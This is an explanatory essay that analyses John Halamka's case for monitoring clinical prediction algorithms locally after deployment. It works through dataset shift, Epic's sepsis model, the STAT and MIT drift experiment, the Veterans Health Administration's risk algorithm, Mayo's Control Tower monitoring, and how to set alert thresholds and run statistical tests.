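# John Halamka on monitoring clinical algorithms after deployment

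## Halamka's argument and the terms it uses

A clinical algorithm, or model, is software that turns patient data into a prediction, classification or recommendation for use in care. One model might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while another flags a possible fracture on a scan. Developers test such models before hospitals adopt them, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears some of them as medical devices. Models may then undergo post-deployment monitoring, which is repeated measurement of their inputs, accuracy and effects while clinicians are using them. John Halamka of Mayo Clinic argues that this monitoring is necessary because a model that passed its tests in one place and year may fail in another.

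Halamka is an emergency physician who spent more than 20 years as chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to the biography in CXOTalk's *Data and AI Improve Patient Outcomes at the Mayo Clinic* (2024). In January 2020 he joined Mayo Clinic to run Mayo Clinic Platform, which gives developers access to de-identified patient records and helps hospitals test and install their models. He also co-founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit that sets shared standards for health AI. He has discussed monitoring mostly in short columns written with Paul Cerrato, a research analyst at Mayo Clinic Platform, and otherwise in interviews and conference talks.

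### What a test of a model measures

Validation means testing a model on data its developers did not use to build it. If a developer builds a model on 8,000 of one hospital's 10,000 records and tests it on the other 2,000, that is internal validation. Testing the same model on 5,000 patients from a hospital in another state is external validation. If a third hospital is considering buying the model and tests it on its own 1,000 most recent patients, that is local validation, and the result is directly relevant to the patients the hospital will treat.

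*How Do You Construct a Safe, Effective Algorithm?*, by Halamka, Cerrato and Makhni, describes the first two. Developers may begin with patients in their own hospital system and then find an independent facility to show that the model generalises. For the local kind, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues suggest that a hospital first run the model silently, without showing its output to clinicians (*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*).

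Such a test can produce several scores, which do not rise and fall together. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 100 of whom develop sepsis. A model raises an alert on 200 patients, 80 of whom have sepsis.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the model catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are right: 80 of 200, or 40%.

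Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose the model is used, with its software unchanged, at a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. If it catches the same share of them and raises false alarms at the same rate, it finds 16 cases and raises about 131 false alarms, so about 11% of its alerts are right.

Halamka cites the AUC ("area under the curve") more than any other score. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If two patients with sepsis get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it get 0.5 and 0.2, the model orders three of the four possible pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.75. In *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, Halamka and Cerrato describe an AUC of 1.0 as 100 per cent accuracy in detecting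 the complication early, which is a little loose, because a model can rank every patient perfectly and still miss half the cases if the hospital sets the alert threshold too high.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk and about 20 of them have the event, it is well calibrated. If 40 have it, the model understates the risk by half. AUC cannot reveal this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a software update halved every predicted risk, the AUC would not change, but an alert set to fire above 20% would no longer fire for patients whose true risk is 30%. A systematic review, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, warns that a model may also rank patients equally well in every group yet consistently misstate the risk in one of them,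 and calls this the error most likely to alter triage.

Halamka says little about calibration. In their column on building an algorithm, Halamka and colleagues list the contents of a sample report from Validate, Mayo's testing tool: sensitivity, specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly classifies as negative), positive and negative predictive values, AUC and a bias report. Calibration is not on the list, though Finlayson and colleagues tell hospitals to monitor it alongside accuracy.

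Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. It is one cause of performance drift, which is a change over time, usually a decline, in a deployed model's accuracy. Halamka tends to use a single name for both. When an interviewer asked him about approved models whose behaviour fluctuates over time, he called this "data drift or data shift".

### The argument in premises

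Halamka does not lay his case out as a formal argument. Put together from the columns and interviews, it runs as follows.

1. A model's accuracy depends on the data its developers built it on. (He states this.)
2. Such data differ between sites and change with time. (He states this.)
3. So a past test does not guarantee present accuracy. (He says it of particular models; the general form is a reconstruction.)
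4. A decline can go unnoticed unless someone measures it. (This is a reconstruction.)
5. Therefore each site should keep measuring after deployment. (He states the duty to keep measuring; "each site" is partly a reconstruction.)

Halamka's first premise is that algorithms are "only as good as the underlying training data", as he told a conference in August 2021 (covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic’s Halamka on the ‘Perfect Storm’ for Innovation Around AI*). Halamka and Cerrato (2024) likewise wrote in *Weighing the Value of an AI Algorithm* that a safe and effective model must start from a large data set representative of the patients it is meant to serve.

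The second premise combines two claims, that data differ from place to place and that they change over time, and these call for different remedies. If data differ only by place, a hospital can protect itself with one careful local validation before it switches the model on. It has a reason to keep measuring afterwards only if data change over time. Halamka's favourite example, which he gave to CXOTalk in March 2024, is that a model developed in Minnesota may not work so well in rural Georgia. He used the same two places again two years later. Taken alone, this example supports better testing before purchase but not continued monitoring.

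Halamka gives a different example for change over time in *What AI Can Do — And What It Can’t* (2026), an interview published by KFF, a US health policy organisation. In January 2020, Mayo built a model to identify who would benefit from remote care, and deployed it that March. Between those dates, the pandemic raised the share of patients receiving remote care from 3% to 93%, and the model was, in Halamka's words, "completely useless". This establishes the third premise, at least for that model, because a test in January would no longer have been valid by spring.

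It gives less support to the fourth premise, because people could suspect that a telemedicine model from before the pandemic was out of date without a monitoring programme. Some failures are obvious. The University of Michigan's hospital, for example, switched off a sepsis model in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts. The premise needs an example that is harder to notice, and there is one outside Halamka's writing. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports how nearly a decade of dataset shift affected a sepsis model for intensive care. The researchers trained the model on patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 consecutive admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis than it would have in its own period, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A doctor who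 looks after a handful of those patients at a time would have little chance of noticing the change without a count of the errors across admissions.

Halamka comes closest to stating the fourth premise in a remark reported by Southwick (2025) in *Mayo Clinic’s John Halamka*. He says hospitals should watch AI as they would a drug on the market, "to discover where it breaks", which implies that they do not already know.

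The fourth step, that a decline can go unnoticed, also does not establish the conclusion that every hospital should keep looking for one. Measurement takes staff and data, so the conclusion follows only if monitoring prevents enough harm to justify using them, a premise Halamka does not state. His account of how Mayo approves models suggests that the balance varies a good deal between models. He told KFF that Mayo sorts each model into one of six ranks according to what happens if it is wrong. Bad advice to eat more vegetables harms almost no one, whereas a model that injects insulin automatically could put a patient in a coma. Yet in the same interview he asked for surveillance "on every use of the technology", without mentioning rank. He may well intend the insulin model to be watched far more closely than the vegetable one, which would be natural, but he does not say so.

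### How the view developed

Halamka wrote about dataset shift before he wrote about monitoring. *Shift Happens*, a column he and Cerrato published on 28 July 2021, summarises the letter that Finlayson and colleagues had published two weeks earlier. Halamka and Cerrato define dataset shift "in simple English" as a change over time that leaves the data at the point of use different from the data used in development. This is narrower than the letter's definition, which covers any mismatch between the two, and narrower than the column's own examples, some of which concern a move from one kind of hospital to another. They recommend that medical, clinical and IT leaders keep talking to one another, and that clinicians "in the trenches" look out for subtle changes in practice. When a mismatch turns up, they suggest that the hospital remap the variables, retrain or redesign the model, or trace the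 root cause. The column never uses the word "monitor", although Finlayson and colleagues had explicitly told hospital governance teams to set up protocols for monitoring and updating their AI.

In their April 2022 column on misaligned algorithms, Halamka and Cerrato say that strong evidence shows many algorithms gradually lose accuracy. They describe an experiment by MIT and the news outlet STAT on records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose IT Halamka used to run. They also relay a proposal from Nigam Shah, a data scientist at Stanford, to update predictive tools on a regular schedule, with a notice saying, for example, that the AUC falls by 0.26 a year and that the model needs retraining every eight months. Those figures can only be illustrative, because a loss of 0.26 in a year would take a respectable model from 0.76 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The column ends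 with the launch of CHAI.

Over the next two years, Halamka regularly included monitoring in his lists, usually near the end. *Paving the Road to AI Excellency* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2023) lists "postimplementation monitoring" among the many qualities that CHAI's first blueprint covers, and quotes the hope expressed in the blueprint for a shared platform that could "detect performance degradation due to data shift". *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, January 2024) makes ongoing monitoring the fifth of five goals for a proposed network of independent testing bodies. *Deployment is King* (Halamka and Cerrato, October 2024) describes how Mayo checks a model's regulatory compliance, technology and performance before a hospital installs it, but does not mention checking it again afterward.

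The column on building a safe algorithm best shows how little space monitoring gets compared with other steps. The page is undated, but the news aggregator Mediformatica listed it on 13 November 2024. Halamka and colleagues describe the steps in a "Wheel of AI": choosing a problem, finding and securing data, training the model, auditing and validating it, determining whether it needs FDA clearance, fitting it into the hospital's workflow, and persuading clinicians to use it. Data and validation get several paragraphs. Monitoring comes last and gets one sentence, in which they write that once a model is in use and has caught on, someone must check over time that it does what its developers said it would. They do not mention there whether patients are better off.

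By 2025 the emphasis had begun to change. Halamka made the drug comparison on stage in February. In April, Halamka and Cerrato (2025) argued in *Finding the Best AI Algorithms* that FDA clearance alone does not justify adopting a model, partly because developers seldom test models outside the setting where they trained them. They also reported CHAI's call for rigorous monitoring of models already on the market.

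Halamka's fullest statement is the KFF interview of 5 May 2026. He said surveillance should check whether each use of an algorithm worked and whether it brought benefit or harm, and that "constant fine tuning" should follow. This goes well beyond the 2024 sentence because it covers the patient's outcome as well as the model's accuracy. When the host, Chip Kahn, first asked how Mayo decides what to adopt, Halamka described steps taken before a model goes live: documents recording its training data and performance, the six ranks of risk, and an approval that takes a week or two. He discussed monitoring only when Kahn asked how anyone could be sure of the same results a month later.

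Halamka argues for monitoring more than he specifies it. He does not say which scores a hospital should track, how often, on how many patients, or how far a score may fall before someone retrains the model or turns it off. In *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, he and Cerrato describe Mayo's own oversight and list "life-cycle management" last among the things reviewers consider before approval, without explaining what it involves. Columns of this length leave little room for protocols, but he is specific about the checks that come before deployment, down to the contents of a Validate report. The working detail on what comes after tends to come from other people. In Chilcast's *Building Responsible AI for Healthcare*, a panel discussion with Halamka and Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins researcher who runs a clinical AI company, Saria rather than Halamka described the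 steps, which are to measure the model in the background at the new site, tune it to that site's patients, and then keep watching for drift and adapt as it appears.

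## Why a model validated once can fail elsewhere or later

A model that performs badly at a hospital may never have worked on that hospital's patients, even if it did well where its developer tested it (a site failure), or it may have worked there at first and then got worse (a decline over time). If a vendor advertises an AUC of 0.80 and the hospital measures 0.65 in its third year of use, the model may have lost 0.15 since installation, or it may have been at 0.65 from the first day. The hospital can tell which only if the model's performance was also measured there earlier. Halamka often uses "dataset shift" for both problems, and one of the cases he presents as a decline looks more like a failure from the start.

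### Where dataset shift comes from

Halamka takes his causes of dataset shift from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, where Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues group 14 causes into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. The paper's supplement gives published examples.

Changes in technology affect the equipment and software that produce a model's inputs. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded even identical measurements slightly differently. After researchers modified the input data, the model worked with both systems.

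A model can perform worse when patients or their treatment differ from those in the data used to develop it. A model for predicting outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Changes in treatment can have a similar effect without any change of hospital. A model of cardiovascular risk became badly calibrated over the years, most likely because more people were taking statins.

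The third heading, behaviour, covers what clinicians, patients and administrators do. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. Hospitals were probably recording sepsis differently, but a model that relied on those records would still have been affected.

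Such changes matter because a model uses whatever patterns predicted the outcome in its development data, including some that have little to do with disease. Researchers gave one hip fracture model only X-rays, yet its predictions depended heavily on the scanner's make and the date of the order. Its performance dropped when they compared patients who were alike in these respects. Halamka and Cerrato give a related example of a model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because patients with asthma often got faster and more intensive treatment. It could disappear in a hospital that did not treat them that way.

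The three headings classify failures by cause, but most of the causes can either differ between hospitals or change over time at one hospital. A scanner unlike those used in validation, for example, may already be in use at another hospital or may be installed at the same hospital later. A hospital that knows only that technology caused a failure therefore cannot tell whether a test before purchase would have caught it.

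### Halamka's cases, sorted

Halamka's examples from practice fall on both sides of the line.

| Case | Cause | Kind of failure | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care model | Population and setting | Site | A test on the health system's own patients |
| Stroke detector | Technology | Site | A test on Mayo's own scans |
| Algorithms moved across Washington, DC | Population and setting | Site | A test at the new clinic |
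| Vendor's software update | Technology | Over time | A check after the update |
| Telemedicine model | Population and behaviour | Over time | A new test once the pandemic began |

The palliative care model was trained on data from the community around Rochester, Minnesota, where Mayo has its headquarters. According to Halamka and Cerrato, it did not work well across Mayo's health system because patients at a referral hospital are much sicker than those at a local one. Their explanation is plausible, though they give no scores, and it does not depend on any change over time.

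A vendor ran CT scans from 10 known stroke patients at Mayo through its stroke detector, which identified one of them. Mayo's physicists had cut the radiation dose to a quarter of the industry standard, which changed the images' signal-to-noise ratio, and the vendor had not trained its system on images like these. Ten patients is a tiny sample, and since all of them had strokes, the test could not measure false alarms. But a detector that caught half of all strokes would find one or none in 10 in only about one in 100 such tests, so a local validation can expose a serious failure using very few patients.

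Halamka told KFF about another failure at a new site, from roughly 20 years ago. Microsoft took algorithms developed at MedStar, a Washington hospital group whose patients typically had insurance, to a clinic six blocks away that mostly served people on Medicaid, the public programme for those with low incomes. "It didn't work at all," he said. He gave no figures, and offered differences in diet and in taking medication only as possible reasons. The anecdote is still better evidence than his more familiar comparison of Minnesota and rural Georgia, which he told the same interviewer he was making up.

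Halamka's clearest example of change over time is a minor software release from a vendor that altered the format of its results and broke one of Mayo's algorithms. No test before purchase could have found this fault, because it did not yet exist. He and Cerrato also imagine a less noticeable failure, in which an update to the records system renames "fever" as "pyrexia" in a drop-down menu. A sepsis model that relies on the old term may then stop registering fevers while still producing scores that look normal.

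The telemedicine model that the pandemic made obsolete in early 2020 is a more dramatic example but harder to use as evidence. It was out of date at launch or within weeks, so a second test around then might have been enough to catch the problem. The case shows little about what happens to a model over several years of ordinary use.

### Epic's sepsis tool

Halamka's most prominent example of decline is a sepsis model from outside Mayo. Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, sells the model, and hundreds of hospitals have installed it. In 2021, Halamka and Cerrato wrote that COVID-19 had changed the characteristics of patients and made the model ineffective. In their 2022 column on misaligned algorithms, they cited Epic's own AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and said that the model's predictive value had since dropped significantly because of the pandemic.

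The best-known poor result comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), in which University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. The sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. The pandemic cannot explain this result, because all the stays took place before COVID-19 reached the United States.

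Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave a different explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, its developers had built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of sepsis and its timing. Because the two tests used different definitions, the difference between 0.76–0.83 and 0.63 does not show that the model got worse.

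The model did run into trouble during the pandemic, but Michigan's pause of the alerts in April 2020 was a separate event, which followed complaints from nurses that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, yet alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. They did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct. The increase would still have been a good reason to pause the alerts, since staff were already stretched, but it doesn't show that the model had become less accurate.

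Like Halamka, the trade publication DHInsights merged the two events. It described the 2018–2019 evaluation in *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* and then gave the pandemic as the reason for the evaluation's findings.

Studies of Epic's tool provide much stronger evidence that performance varies by site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and reports an AUC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

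In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems, in roughly the same years. The newer version did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but differences remained even though each health system had first tuned it on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, even if nothing had changed since installation.

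### The STAT and MIT experiment

To find evidence of decline, researchers need to follow one model at one hospital for years. STAT and MIT did this with past records in the experiment that Halamka and Cerrato described in their 2022 column. Yang, Karstens and colleagues explained the methods in a technical supplement, *AI Gone Astray* (2022).

The researchers used the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess from 2008 to 2019 to predict, from 24 hours of data, whether a patient would develop sepsis six hours later. Epic and a smaller vendor, Dascena, keep their sepsis models private, so the researchers built imitations from the inputs each company is known to use. The Dascena version used only age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. The Epic version used more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication and diagnoses. They built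 each version twice, once as a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) and once as a neural network that processes the data hour by hour. All the models in the table below were trained on patients from 2008–2010, and the figures are AUCs on patients from each period who were left out of training.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic imitation, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
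| Epic imitation, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Dascena imitation, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena imitation, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Epic imitation, neural network, no diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |

The fall from 0.729 to 0.525, which left the model little better than guessing, is the worst result in the table. The model lost almost nothing up to 2013 and then dropped sharply. In October 2015, the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard set of diagnosis codes, and a model trained only on the old codes could not use the new ones. When the researchers removed the codes and retrained the network, its decline over the decade shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. The switch does not explain every decline, however, because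 the logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes.

The researchers also found a change in how doctors tested for infection. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. In later years, doctors took fewer samples in a patient's first 10 hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. This shift in the event the models had to predict may account for some of the apparent decline.

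Halamka and Cerrato correctly describe the switch of codes. They also write that the hospital's acquisitions, including Lahey Health in 2019, brought in suburban patients who had "a major impact" on accuracy. But according to the supplement, clinicians told the researchers only that acquisitions and partnerships could have changed testing practices, and the researchers did not test this. A merger in 2019 also cannot explain an AUC that was already 0.578 in 2014–2016.

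The column leaves out the results that count against a general decline. It mentions that the team also built models to predict death and length of stay, but gives scores only for sepsis. In the supplement, the neural network's score for length of stay fell from 0.661 to 0.564, while the score of the network for death rose from 0.745 to 0.777. The column also does not mention that the models using vital signs held up much better. Yang and colleagues caution that their results do not directly reflect how the commercial products perform, and that a hospital might have retrained its model in the meantime.

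This pattern is also a problem for Nigam Shah's idea of stating a yearly loss of AUC for each tool. A yearly rate would have described the Epic-style network badly, because it needed little attention for several years but urgent attention after one month in 2015.

### How much models decline in ordinary use

The STAT and MIT researchers tested imitations of algorithms on past data from one hospital. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a real algorithm, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate a patient's chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. Using 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans, the team recalculated each December's scores from 2016 to 2020 with the original formula and checked what had happened to the patients by the following March.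 Their main analysis covered the 10% of patients with the highest scores.

No measure drifted significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Over the whole period, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,300 more false positives. Most of the changes in the algorithm's inputs, such as fewer office visits and more telehealth, came with the pandemic.

It is less clear that the algorithm itself had got worse. Its AUC stayed stable, and it flagged about 48% of the patients who went on to be admitted or die in both the first and the last year. The outcome had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, which by itself lowers positive predictive value. Even if the algorithm had caught the same share of cases as in 2016, its positive predictive value would have dropped to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the change. Calibration did worsen among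 the patients at highest risk, which is stronger evidence that the algorithm had got worse.

The timing also complicates the link with COVID-19. About two-thirds of the fall occurred between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Outcomes for the later group run only to March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last weeks. Kolla and colleagues compare 2016 with 2018, and 2019 with 2020, but do not analyse the change from 2018 to 2019. Some of the drift may therefore have an unidentified cause.

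Other models have lost little accuracy over time. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong tested models on intensive care patients from 2018. A model trained on patients from 2008 predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on patients from 2017. The mortality model at Beth Israel Deaconess was also stable. One possible reason for both results is that death, unlike sepsis, does not depend on who orders which test.

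The evidence supports both parts of Halamka's second premise, that data differ between sites and change with time. The palliative care model, the stroke detector and Epic's uneven results support the claim about sites. The vendor's update, the telemedicine model and the switch of diagnosis codes support the claim about time, and with it his conclusion that a sound test can go out of date. The veterans' algorithm best supports the premise that a decline can go unnoticed, since a doctor would hardly notice that 14 rather than 18 of every 100 flagged patients later fell seriously ill. These cases do not establish a standard rate of decline. On one hospital's records over one decade, one model's AUC fell by 0.20 and another's rose by 0.03, so a hospital cannot infer from a model's age how far it has drifted.

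## What continuous local monitoring measures, and for whom

Halamka told KFF in May 2026 that AI needs drug-style surveillance "on every use". He wanted it to show whether the tool had worked and whether it had helped or harmed. A hospital can tell whether a prediction was right once it knows what happened to the patient, but it is much harder to tell whether the prediction helped. If a model flags a patient, a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, nobody can tell whether the same patient would have recovered without the alert. Detecting benefit or harm usually requires comparing groups of patients.

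### The comparison with drugs

Regulators approve a drug after trials on a limited number of patients, then monitor its effects in the larger, more varied population that takes it. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* applies the same reasoning to AI. Peter Embí, a medical informatics researcher, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. The paper points out that drugs can be black boxes too, since doctors widely prescribe some whose mechanism nobody fully understands. The comparison supports Halamka's view that algorithms should still be checked after approval.

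Models are less like drugs in where they fail, and this difference is the best argument for monitoring them locally. A tablet has the same ingredients in Minnesota and Georgia, so regulators can combine reports from everywhere to find a rare side effect. But a model depends on each hospital's own records, so a new laboratory code can break it at one hospital and nowhere else, and reports from other hospitals would not reveal the fault.

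Model failures can also be harder to notice than drug side effects. A patient may report a rash after taking a tablet, but when a model fails to produce an alert, there is nothing for anyone to see. Davis, Embí and Matheny write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) that hospitals have nevertheless long relied on users' complaints. They would keep complaints as a last resort, because patients may come to harm before anyone notices a problem. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise describes complaints and reports of serious incidents as unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI.

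Monitoring "every use" goes further than drug surveillance, in which nobody checks the effect of every dose. It is also far more than hospitals have been doing. One chief medical informatics officer interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first rule was to check each model at least once a year.

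Halamka gave KFF a reason not to ask clinicians to record the result of every use of an algorithm. He said that in 2009 federal agencies each made reasonable requests for data, but together the requests left doctors and nurses entering 140 items during an 11-minute visit. Monitoring will have to rely mostly on data that hospitals already collect.

Software can estimate the uncertainty of every prediction a model makes. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a system that does this for a radiology model looking for brain bleeds and warns the radiologist when confidence is low. But low confidence is not the same as an error, and the warning does not show whether the patient benefited.

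### Inputs, accuracy and effects on care

Teams at Stanford and Mayo have published the steps they follow. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. It has three parts:

- **System integrity:** whether the software is running, and whether changes to other IT systems have disrupted it.
- **Performance:** whether the model stays accurate as medical practice and its input data change.
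- **Impact:** whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

Each tool's monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. Halamka's questions cover performance and impact but not system integrity.

Mayo's experience suggests this is a significant omission. In 2024, Faust, Wilson and colleagues described in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* how they monitored Control Tower, a model that predicts which patients at two Mayo hospitals in Rochester need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four team members took turns, a month at a time, checking it every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes. They compared the past two weeks with the training data, looking at the average and spread of each input, missing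 values and the distribution of risk scores. They also checked how many scores the model had produced, because a day with none probably meant something had broken.

These checks revealed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which doctors use to look for heart damage. The cause was a new laboratory code that was missing from the training data. The team linked it to the existing troponin input, which solved the problem without retraining. Faust and colleagues also list 14 errors from 2019 to 2023, nearly all faults in databases, servers or software connections. The list comes from emails with IT staff, so it probably overstates the share of such faults. Still, any of these faults could have left clinicians with missing or outdated scores.

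The team could not check whether Control Tower's predictions were right because it had not collected data on which patients actually received palliative care. It had planned to, but other work took priority, so it monitored the risk scores instead. Over two years the average score rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues call a functionally small trend. The total rise was about 3.7%, and without outcome data the team could not tell whether patients' needs had risen too. As of July 2023, Mayo's platform covered every use of the model, but the team could not use it to answer Halamka's question, "did it work?"

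Monitoring a model's inputs is a poor substitute for monitoring outcomes. An input may change a great deal without affecting accuracy if the model gives it little weight. A new treatment may also lower patients' risk without changing their recorded inputs, so that the model overstates their risk. When outcomes are available, Faust and colleagues recommend tracking measures including AUC, calibration and differences between subgroups.

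Outcomes can take months to arrive, but a hospital can count some of a model's decisions immediately. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, cite a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model had not changed. A clinic that counted recalls each week could spot such a jump long before it knew which women had cancer.

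To measure effects on care, a hospital has to follow what clinicians do with the predictions and what happens to patients. HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* reports that, with the veterans' risk algorithm, false positives among palliative care referrals rose from 61% to 69%. That suggests wasted referrals, though it does not show whether any veteran's health suffered.

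*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) warns that comparing patients' outcomes before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time or outcomes may already have been improving or worsening. Randomised trials give better evidence. Mayo ran one of Control Tower between 2019 and 2022, introducing the tool in stages so that researchers could compare patients with and without it over the same period.

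### Deciding when to act

Monitoring is of little use if staff disagree about what counts as a problem. In an example from Faust and colleagues, one team member might ignore a 5% shift in an input while another might want to fix it at once. Their team discussed such changes by email because they thought it impractical to set a separate limit for every input.

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives examples of fixed limits. Software would raise an alert if accuracy differed by more than 10% between subgroups, or if the population stability index, a measure of how far the data have shifted from their original distribution, exceeded 0.25. Data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts would then decide whether to intervene. Fixed limits make responses more consistent, but a 10% gap in accuracy matters much more in a model that controls insulin than in one that recommends vegetables.

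Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, propose giving each model a warning threshold and a higher threshold for action, both set according to the model's use. Triage tools need strict limits because even a small rise in missed cases can be dangerous, whereas more false alarms are acceptable in screening tools. A sudden, large change in a triage tool might justify suspending it, while a slow, small change in a screening tool could wait for routine recalibration.

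Clinicians also need to know when a model is unreliable. Mayo's protocol for Control Tower used four colours. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant that there were possible problems, such as day-old scores, and that clinicians should use their judgement. Red meant that they should stop using the tool, for example because an input was missing entirely.

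Switching a model off is not always the safest choice. Halamka told KFF that if his own AUC were 0.6 and an algorithm's were 0.8, patients would probably prefer the algorithm. By the same reasoning, a model whose AUC had fallen from 0.80 to 0.72 might still be better than no model until the hospital could repair it.

A hospital also has to distinguish a real decline from chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate tests for changes in the data and losses of performance. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest loss the hospital will accept. The performance test starts from the assumption that

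M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and raises an alarm only if the data make this assumption implausible. Suppose a model started with an AUC of 0.80 and the hospital will accept a loss of 0.05. A measured AUC of 0.70 would raise an alarm if it came from thousands of patients, but might not if it came from 50. The hospital decides in advance how often it is willing to raise a false alarm.

The allowance τ matters because, with enough data, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant, as the slow rise in Control Tower's scores did. Davis and colleagues warn that automatic monitoring could trigger updates for changes that make no clinical difference.

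### Patients for whom a model works less well

A model's average performance can stay within its limits while its performance for one group falls sharply. Suppose 200 patients at a hospital have a condition, 180 from a majority group and 20 from a minority. A model detects 162 of the 180 and 10 of the 20, or 86% overall. A year later, with the same number of patients in each group, it still detects 162 in the majority but only 6 in the minority. The overall rate has only fallen to 84%, and a hospital that looked only at that rate would probably do nothing.

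Reporting the groups separately shows a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 30% in the minority, but 20 cases are too few to confirm it. If the model's true detection rate had been 40% in both years, chance would produce a drop at least this large about one time in eight. The hospital would need roughly 90 cases from each period to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall from 50% to 30%. Monitoring more groups makes false alarms more common. With ten separate groups of 20, at least one would show such a drop by chance in about three out of four yearly comparisons.

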